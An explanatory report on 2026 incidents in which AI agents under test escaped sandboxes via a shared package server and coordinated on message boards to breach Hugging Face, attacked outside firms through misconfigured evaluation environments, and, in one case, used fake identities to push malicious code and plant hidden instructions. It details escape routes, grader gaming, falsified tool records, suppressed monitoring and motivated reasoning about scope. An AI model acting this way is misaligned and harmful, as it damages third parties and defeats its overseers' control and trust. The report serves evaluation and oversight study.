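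Wang describes her case as an internal matter unrelated to any outside group. OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but the department failed to do so. She then opened a sensitive email by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access. If this is accurate, the underlying fault was that nobody removed temporary access when the task ended, which is a common fault in maintenance.

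OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers say the relevant ones were still being developed. Both could be true if OpenAI had a clear general rule on confidential information but had not decided how it applied to an auditor during an investigation. OpenAI could resolve much of this disagreement by publishing the rule, with any secrets removed. Charnock and colleagues recommend appointing a dedicated liaison for each evaluation, which was roughly Korbak's role. A liaison also needs written instructions on what to share and a named person to ask in doubtful cases.

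Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to stop working with METR or to give outside auditors much less access. OpenAI continued to work with METR, and in November named it as one of four organisations whose staff would work inside the company.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

Other industries have long had outside evaluators work on site. Casper and colleagues give the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. An evaluator at the developer's site can use sensitive material without taking a copy away, and can ask the people who made it questions.

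Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as its employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on September 12, 2026. On November 16, OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes a secure on-site environment, procedures for disputes and rules on conflicts of interest. Six people from Apollo Research are to spend four months examining whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

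*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce, sets out the terms in more detail. Transluce was to have six weeks of access from early December to raw reasoning, selected internal tests, transcripts and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI vets Transluce's staff and supplies the devices they use on site, as a careful owner of an isolated system would for a visiting technician. Transluce takes no payment. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

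OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. Vetting and company-owned devices guard against leaks without much affecting what evaluators can conclude. The publication ban is a bigger drawback, because outsiders know least about the models OpenAI hasn't released. Transluce can partly make up for this using its rights to give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to tell the public which access requests OpenAI refused.

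Transluce itself says that this access is not comparable to an employee's. Many AI safety researchers consider the programme far short of what OpenAI promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge, but welcomes the choice of credible evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them. After the pilot, Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

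## OpenAI's isolated tests and the package server, May to July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill used the package server to get out of their sandboxes and break into Hugging Face. Agents had been leaving each other notes on the server since May. OpenAI staff noticed parts of this activity three times before the attack, but the tests continued except for a short pause in early July.

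### A shared server with an outside connection

OpenAI ran the package server itself using Artifactory, a product of the software company JFrog. According to its technical report of August 26, OpenAI had set up the server partly as a security measure, to reduce the sandboxes' direct contact with the internet.

Agents were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet, but many of them used the same package server with the same login. The server was connected to the internet, so the isolation of every sandbox that used it depended on the server having no serious flaws.

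### Notes between agents in May and June

On May 8, during a training run, an agent received a spreadsheet task with links to Google Drive files, which it could not open without internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried to reach the files through the package server. The attempt failed but left a file on the server.

On May 12, another agent was missing a protein database file. It reasoned that an agent in a different sandbox might have the file, and left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own, using the server as what Lampson called a storage channel. The shared login let them write to the server without breaking into anything.

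By May 26, agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet, helped in part by information in the notes. The same day, agents in a separate experiment with limited web access through another service used Hugging Face logins exposed online to create a repository on the site. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this to the later attack. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed instances of forbidden internet access.

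The trouble got worse during ExploitGym, a capture-the-flag test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a program to get hidden text. On June 26, agents in the test used the shared login and a previously unknown flaw to become administrators of the package server. On June 27, a security tool flagged agents probing the research network. The responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and worked out that agents were using the server as a message board and as a way to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

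This was probably OpenAI's best chance to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which was still two weeks away. The responders had already identified the test, the message board and the server's role. OpenAI has not explained the advice, but it may have been hard to tell an attack from a test in which agents were supposed to attack things. Snowden's copying went unnoticed for a similar reason.

### The outage and the restart

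Late on July 4, the agents' heavy use of the package server made it unavailable. While restoring it the next day, staff found an unauthorised account and other changes that showed someone had taken administrator control. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' logins. A rebuilt server came online on July 6. By then, OpenAI had removed the shared login from new sandboxes and blocked the flaw it knew about, which it reported to JFrog. The rebuild erased the notes. The hacking tests resumed on July 7.

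These repairs would have been reasonable against an outside intruder. But OpenAI then started more agents on the same impossible tasks and gave them access to a server that was still connected to the internet. Responders had identified the message board on June 27, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about it or understand its importance.

The rebuild also could not undo what the models had learned. OpenAI says the research model behind most of the later attack was being trained while agents had internet access and the earlier message board. Deleting the notes would not have removed any tendency it had learned to look for such a board again.

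### The attack on Hugging Face

Shortly after midnight UTC on July 8, an agent used the rebuilt server to reach a public website. That afternoon agents set up another message board, this time without the shared login. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives the most detailed account of what they did there. The main board began late that evening, when an agent stuck on an impossible task asked for ideas.

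OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never used the board. METR counted roughly 1,200 that used it between July 8 and 13. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model. OpenAI had trained that model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release it. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, though OpenAI had turned off some of its safeguards for the test.

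On July 9, agents broke into an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was using to run a related hacking test. The application gave them a base outside OpenAI. Modal said the break-in did not compromise its own platform. The next day, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and posted them on the board.

On July 11 agents combined exposed credentials with previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's systems. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one worker, a program that processes datasets, to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines. In total they ran commands on 41 workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face said the agents also accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI's statement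 that the incident did not affect customer data refers only to OpenAI's own customers.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off the agents' access on July 13. By then the attack had slowed, because many of the agents, including all the most important coordinators, had stopped running early on July 12. METR suspects that some outside process ended their runs but could not identify it. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack.

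### Detection and the model weights

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI's own monitoring flagged unusual activity involving the package server's credentials, but responders did not begin stopping the ExploitGym runs until 17:37. Over those five and a half hours, agents did some of the most serious damage to OpenAI's systems. They read 956 secrets from a cloud storage service for passwords and keys, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and took administrator control of a research cluster. Some of the agents that day ran on a different research model and used material that earlier agents had left on the package server.

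On July 20, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. When they contacted Hugging Face, they learned that it had already replaced two of the credentials in response to the intrusion, which allowed the companies to connect their investigations. OpenAI's responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used as message boards and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

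There is no public evidence that any model weights left OpenAI. The agents acted on outside systems while the models ran on OpenAI's own servers. The agents copied credentials, code and data, but neither OpenAI nor METR reports that they copied weights or tried to. OpenAI had shut down the research models in that family and locked down their weights by July 23, but on July 29 it found another version still running and shut it down.

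The evidence on weights is incomplete because OpenAI's technical report does not explain whether the 956 secrets or the compromised cluster could have given agents access to them, and METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the security breach. Finding another version six days later suggests that OpenAI did not immediately have a complete list of where the models were running.

### Why the agents looked for a way out

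OpenAI attributes the incident partly to how it trained the models and partly to how it ran the tests. Training rewards a model for completing tasks, which reinforces whatever behaviour earned the reward, including shortcuts. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent got into the environment where the original was stored and copied it from there, and the training system rewarded the agent for the copy.

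OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for such shortcuts. Serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had also become more common. OpenAI thinks the communication began as a side effect of training agents to work in teams with an approved tool. METR did not examine the training records behind these findings.

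Agents had a reason to use what they had learned when they couldn't solve a task. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The agents rarely gave up, and those that spent more effort on reasoning were more likely to find the board. Hard tasks also keep agents working longer, so these figures don't separate the effect of difficulty from that of time spent working.

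Once agents found the board, they also took on each other's goals. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not cover them. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. A few agents declined to take part, including one that wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical".

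The shared login made the first message board possible and helped agents take control of the server in June. OpenAI removed the login from new sandboxes in the rebuild, but agents had another board within two days. The login was therefore a cause of the early trouble, but the attack did not require it.

OpenAI monitored agents' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these tests. Two employees had warned executives about this gap months earlier. An internal team saw the message board in late May and responders saw it again in June, but the leaders handling the July outage did not know about it. OpenAI accepts that some of these early signals should have led to an earlier response.

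Better training might have made the agents less inclined to leave, but the package server's internet connection made it possible. OpenAI could have copied the necessary packages inside before the test began, as the owner of a one-way link has to. This would have been less convenient, but the isolation would not have depended on the agents' motives or on JFrog's software having no flaws. OpenAI later removed the package server from this environment and tightened its network restrictions.

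### Would OpenAI's other safeguards have helped?

OpenAI says its current monitoring of written reasoning, which was not running during the tests, would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. "Current" here means late August, by which time OpenAI had improved the system's ability to detect the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. The claim therefore doesn't show that the monitoring OpenAI had in early July would have done as well, or that the August version would catch a different kind of attack.

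Even a simple monitor would plausibly still have noticed something if it had read the agents' reasoning, because they wrote openly about what they were doing. When one agent discovered the message board, it wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!" Many also acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task.

An alert from OpenAI's monitor would have helped only if staff had acted on it. On June 27 they received an alert from a different tool, identified the cause and let the test continue. OpenAI doesn't say exactly when its monitor would have alerted staff. If the alert had come only slightly more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, even stopping everything immediately would have been too late to prevent agents from breaking into the application on Modal.

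Agents may also interfere with monitoring. According to Boone's (2026) account of California's lawsuit, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This doesn't refute OpenAI's claim about July, but it is a reason to keep the monitor and its credentials where agents can't access them. The agents that got into the secrets service on July 19 found credentials for a security tool there.

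OpenAI also claims that its production setup, which includes the software that runs the model and the instructions given to it, can reduce agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. OpenAI measured this in a new version of ExploitGym, built after the incident, by comparing the production setup with the simpler instructions it gives research models.

The result is preliminary. OpenAI's technical report attributes the reduction to the ChatGPT setup in one place and to the setup of Codex, the company's coding agent, in another. The report doesn't give the number of trials or the underlying rates, and the phrase "can drop" doesn't specify how often the reduction is that large.

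Even a real 100-fold reduction would matter less when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. If it applied evenly to the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, about seven would remain, and it took only one agent to find the logins that the others used. But the message board depended on many agents taking part. With only seven, it might never have become useful, and the attack could then have shrunk by much more than 100-fold or never happened.

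The production safeguards also can't simply replace isolation in a test of maximum hacking skill, because OpenAI found that its customer filters would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym responses. Instructions to stay within the assigned system are easier to keep in such a test, because breaking into Hugging Face was not part of the skill OpenAI wanted to measure. A reviewer that checks risky actions before they happen could also work if it allowed attacks on the practice target and blocked all others. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI's existing reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each incident transcript tested.

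### What METR and Redwood found

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, along with the messages on the main board. Their findings largely agree with OpenAI's on how the message board worked and how impossible tasks led agents to it, but differ or go further on the agents' motives and on tampering with records.

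In its first notice, OpenAI said the models had attacked Hugging Face to get the solutions to their test. METR found that most agents focused more on how OpenAI would grade them. The agents already had a way to produce the hidden text for any task. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the full report that they developed it within four hours.

The agents already had the text, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check whether they had obtained it by the intended method. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how to fool this check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the text they had, and the attack could not have improved their scores.

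METR used a model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' attempts. The grader was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or attempts were for about 30%. METR did not check these classifications in detail. If they are roughly right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the temptation, because many agents wanted information about the grading.

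Some agents also gave up their own chances of success to help others, running experiments that were likely to crash their sandbox or ruin their task so that the rest could learn from the result. Coordinating agents recruited volunteers with little budget left and sometimes pressured them. METR concluded that the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Testing one agent at a time could therefore underestimate what many agents can do with a shared place to leave notes.

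METR's finding on tampering is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's account. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to falsify tool records affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts it received from OpenAI, where the transcript showed a different command or result from the real one. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, and it saw no agent succeed in changing an earlier part of its transcript. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use a different record from the transcripts METR received, but neither organisation explains the difference. Either way, a reviewer should not rely solely on a record that the agent under review may be able to alter.

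No agent in METR's transcripts alerted a human. A search found between three and six that considered it, and some of those reasoned that reporting was not their task or that there was nobody to tell. The agents had no obvious channel for reporting and did not look for one, whereas Teixeira's colleagues reported some of what they saw to a supervisor. OpenAI could provide a channel, though agents that help each other cheat might not use it much.

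The investigation was independent in some important respects. METR took no payment, although it used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. It published its findings without first seeing OpenAI's report. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but METR says the company removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted.

OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation, which covered June 26 to July 13. Almost all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. METR did not assess the notes from May, the July 19 attack on OpenAI's own cluster, the effectiveness of the safeguards, or the company's response. As a result, outsiders have independent evidence of how the agents behaved but still rely mainly on OpenAI for what its staff knew and did.

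METR had too many long transcripts to read by hand, so it used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for much of the analysis. METR found that the model made mistakes and often adopted the perspective of the agents it was reviewing. METR saw no sign that the model had lied but could not rule this out. The broad counts are based on a large set of messages and several cross-checks, so they are more reliable than the finer judgements about motive or deception.

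### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on November 16, 2026. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the preceding weeks. The state makes these allegations "based on information and belief" and has not yet proved them in court.

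OpenAI's own timeline lends some support to the claim that it could have foreseen the attack. Staff had found agents in control of the package server two days before the tests resumed, so the company could have expected another attempt even though it did not know about the particular flaws that agents used in July. Whether this amounts to a public nuisance or an unfair business practice under California law is a separate question for the court.

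Xinhua reports that the complaint also alleges OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. How much this gap matters depends on what counts as losing control. An agent briefly opening a forbidden website is much less serious than one breaking into another company. In July, OpenAI said it had found no other activity that matched the Hugging Face attack in scale or severity.

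The complaint conflicts with OpenAI's published timeline on one point. The state says OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI says its own alert on July 19 started the investigation and that it contacted Hugging Face the next day. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion three days before the alert but had not identified OpenAI's agents as the source.

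The state is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and give up any profits from them. It also seeks a penalty of $2,500 for each proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law by each defendant. For a company of OpenAI's size, the orders would probably matter more than the penalties unless the court counted a very large number of violations.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. METR mentions reports of other companies' agents using improvised message boards. These reports support Pusateri's point about how models behave, but they don't address the state's complaint about how OpenAI supervised its tests.

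## Errors in outside evaluators' test environments, January to August 2026

Two days after OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic started searching its own hacking tests for similar cases. It found that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations unrelated to the tests. An environment that was supposed to be offline had an open internet connection, so the models didn't have to escape from a sandbox.

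The environment belonged to Irregular, a security company that tests models for several AI developers. OpenAI and Meta soon disclosed that their models had also attacked outsiders during Irregular's tests. In late July, agents being tested by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to plant harmful code in a real software project.

### An open connection at Irregular

The Claude models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to find hidden text. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), their instructions described a simulation without internet access. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the setup, and neither knew that the machines were online. The instructions also set no limits on where a model could look for the text. The models ran without the classifiers and monitoring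 that protect the public products, but they had gone through their usual safety training.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents across six runs. It stopped all its hacking evaluations on July 23, the day the review began, and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27. By July 30 it had reached two of the three organisations, neither of which had noticed the break-in. The earliest incident, from April, had gone undetected for about three months.

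In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found a set of runs that its first search had missed. One of them, from January 2026, contained a fourth incident that had gone unnoticed. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records, many of them unrelated to hacking, and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no other case of similar severity.

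| Model | How it came to attack outsiders | Consequence | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 (one run) | Accidentally cut off its own target, failed to abort the task and looked elsewhere | Took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's information | Used up its token budget |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | Took credentials and several hundred rows of data; one run deleted a user account | Lost access, in the most aggressive run |
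| Mythos 5 (one run) | Published a harmful software package meant for the fictional target | 15 outside systems ran it; the model used credentials from one to enter a security company's database | Session timed out |
| Internal research model (one run) | Lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule, then searched nearby addresses | Broke into an outside company's systems and downloaded files | Stopped after recognising a real company |

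The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each, so someone watching live would have had plenty of time to intervene. Mythos 5 spent most of its session trying to open the accounts it needed to publish the package, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. Anthropic thought a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer just an exercise.

Luck helped limit the harm from the package. Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them, and the public collection removed the package within about an hour. An ordinary business that installed it during that hour might have been much less prepared.

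In all four incidents, Claude acted on outside systems, but its weights did not move. Anthropic runs its evaluations on machines without access to its sensitive internal systems, so this isolation protected Anthropic but not the owners of the outside systems.

### How the models responded to signs of a real target

In all four runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real, but it carried on because it assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic later paused the record of one run and asked whether the model was authorised to access the system, the model said yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had given permission, the model conceded every time that its actions weren't permitted.

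Anthropic also replayed key moments of that run with small changes. Without changes, Opus 4.7 acted against the company's site about 69% of the time. Extra evidence that the company was real barely changed this rate. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut it to about 23%, and most of the remaining actions were only reading. A direct prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. The model apparently responded to explicit prohibitions but rarely checked whether it had permission.

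Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet it was using was simulated, partly because the year on its machine was 2026. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as pointing to a real system in only about 1% of its actions.

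The internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. Much later, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped attacking it.

In July, Anthropic noted that only the newest of these three models had stopped without being told to. It said this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. When Anthropic later replayed the moment when the research model had stopped, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts, so its good behaviour in the original run may have been luck.

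The research model was much more likely to stop when it had an approved way to do so. When its instructions let it end a broken task without penalty, it did so in every replay within four turns of losing its target. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to end its task eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's own test software prevented it from doing so. A working way to end the task might therefore have prevented two of the four incidents, even with the internet connection open.

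### Related incidents at OpenAI and Meta

Irregular told OpenAI on July 29 about a similar incident in its tests. According to OpenAI (2026), the models had also been told that they had no internet access. The name of a fictional target matched a real web address, and a model exploited a basic weakness in the real site. It then found credentials and used them to operate the site. Irregular had identified no effects beyond the site's data, but its audit was still under way when OpenAI published this account on August 4.

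The OpenAI incident closely resembles the one with Opus 4.7 and may have involved the same company, although neither developer says so. Opus 4.7 found accounts in the company's system that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left.

Meta confirmed in early August that one of its models had attacked an outside organisation after Irregular inadvertently gave it internet access. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1. A Meta spokesperson told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, that the model had behaved much like the other companies' models, and promised a full account once the company had all the facts.

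### Operational failure or misconduct

Anthropic at first saw its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how reliably the models act as intended). The models had been told that they were offline, and a capture-the-flag exercise is an instruction to attack something. Test environments also often include realistic details, so a target that looks real may not be. Anthropic thought that checking every connection beforehand and watching the runs live could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

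Critics agreed that there had been an operational failure but did not think it excused the models. In a letter to Meta's chief executive, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester called such errors "unacceptable" and pointed out that the models had planned and carried out the attacks themselves. She asked how Meta had trained its model, whether the model's task was solvable and whether the test had encouraged the attack. She also described "an alarming pattern of malicious behavior", which goes further than the evidence. Anthropic found no sign that its models had any goal beyond the exercise.

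By September Anthropic had largely accepted that the models' conduct mattered too. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. It now faulted the models for biased reasoning about whether the targets were real and for recklessness in pursuing the task. It was most concerned about Mythos 5, which was not deterred by moderately strong evidence that the internet was real. Only an unambiguous statement stopped the model from publishing the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

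These experiments support the critics, at least about Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7. Being falsely told that it is offline can explain why a model attacks the first real system it meets, but not why it continues after recognising that the system is real. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

The biased reasoning also makes monitoring harder. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, told Osmonbekov she was taken aback that the developers weren't watching these tests in real time. Anthropic later found that its new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught the behaviour. But a monitor that read the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed Mythos 5's behaviour, because the reasoning would have led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. OpenAI claimed that reading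 its agents' reasoning would have exposed their attack on Hugging Face. Those agents had written openly that the attack was outside their task, so the claim may not apply to a model whose biased reasoning has led it to believe there is no victim.

### AISI's test with intended internet access

AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' hacking classifiers. Between July 25 and 28, it carried out 122 runs with seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

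According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not. They did not cover what the agents were allowed to do with their internet access. AISI had previously thought such instructions might be unnecessary for models with safety training.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted harmful code to a public software project on GitHub. It created several false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept, to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also planted hidden instructions for other people's AI coding assistants.

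The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected the code was harmful had opened it in an isolated environment, an example of isolation working as intended. AISI found no resulting harm to anyone, but acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

AISI's security team noticed the activity on the morning of July 28, after an alert about data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within about an hour of the alert they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. This was much faster than OpenAI's response on July 19. However, the behaviour had begun on July 25, and the alert came from general network monitoring because AISI had no monitoring designed for the test itself.

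GPT-5.6 Sol took both actions in a single run. In one, it used a GitHub credential that another developer's agent had left in public, partly to check whether a system in the test was looking for updates there. In the other, it made a server holding attack material reachable from the internet, but the setup didn't work. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that a Mythos 5 agent had deliberately published its credentials so that other agents on the same test could use them. As with OpenAI's package server, agents exchanged information through a service that the test left open, this time between models from competing companies.

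Errors in the instructions also contributed. In some runs, the instructions prohibited use of the network needed for the intended solution. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI found that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of its ten runs with these faulty instructions. But agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs with correct instructions, so the error only partly explains their behavior.

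AISI's experience also suggests that listing the permitted systems in a model's instructions may not be enough to prevent incidents like those at Irregular. Anthropic had suggested in July that its models probably wouldn't have gone online there if their instructions had clearly included such a list, but AISI's instructions did include one. When Anthropic later added a reminder of the permitted scope to replays of Mythos 5's run, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% if it came three turns earlier. An instruction at the start of a run with more than a thousand actions may have little influence by the end.

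AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for a test instead of granting it by default. It acknowledged that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models became more capable.

### The October replay study

AISI was initially unsure how far the agent had understood that it was acting against real people. iTnews quotes reasoning in which the agent concluded that "GitHub is genuinely real" but still treated the developers as part of the exercise. To investigate, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident for AISI (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

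A model can handle only a limited amount of text at once, so on long tasks the surrounding software periodically replaces the record of the model's work with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues started their replays from the summary just before Mythos 5 submitted the harmful code, and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope. Another program simulated the internet's responses, so nothing reached a real system.

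After about four additions, Mythos 5 wrote more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it continued the attack in every observed replay, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

Six of the seven models in this experiment, all except Opus 5.5, frequently attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that attacking would cause harm. The size of this gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

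Mythos 5 also gave more plainly invalid reasons than the other models for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it often inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the invalid reasons the researchers found pointed towards a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues consider this evidence of motivated reasoning, in which the model favours conclusions that let it continue the task. Motivated reasoning seems more plausible than simple confusion, which should sometimes have produced invalid reasons for stopping.

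The researchers then tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a specified target. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to somebody outside the exercise, and the main reason it gave when it didn't.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
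| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's score of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a model held back mainly by practical obstacles might attack if it were more capable or the attack were easier. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs, it correctly stated in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated. It might behave differently on the real internet, although the attacks were outside its instructions either way.

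### Whether newer Claude models are safer

Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on October 23, the same day as the replay study. The assessment found that Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations in nine of AISI's 43 runs with the model. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the use of false identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

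According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic considered the case about as serious as Mythos 5's harmful package, although the model had departed somewhat less from its task because it tried permitted methods first. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in the four incidents at Irregular, whereas the agent in AISI's test lied to a maintainer and altered what it had written. A mistaken belief that the environment was simulated does not explain such careful efforts to seem trustworthy well, unless the model thought that deceiving people was part of the exercise.

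Anthropic and AISI both found that newer Claude models attacked less often. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have helped, while AISI says the newer models may just have been better at recognising a test of their behaviour. The possibility of such a test appeared in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of the simulated challenges, and much more often in the newer models' reasoning.

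In Anthropic's own simulations, when no solution existed inside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. AISI's figures for the two newer models were 1% and 0.3%. The tests measured different actions in different scenarios, so the results don't contradict each other, but the gap shows how much a reassuring result can depend on the test's design. It would be unwise to relax a test's isolation because a newer model did well in a simulation.

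### One supplier, several developers

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noticed that Irregular had hosted the misconfigured environment described in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures. Including Meta, at least three developers had models that reached the internet from Irregular's tests. These competitors have separate security teams, but the teams did not protect them from an error at a company they all used.

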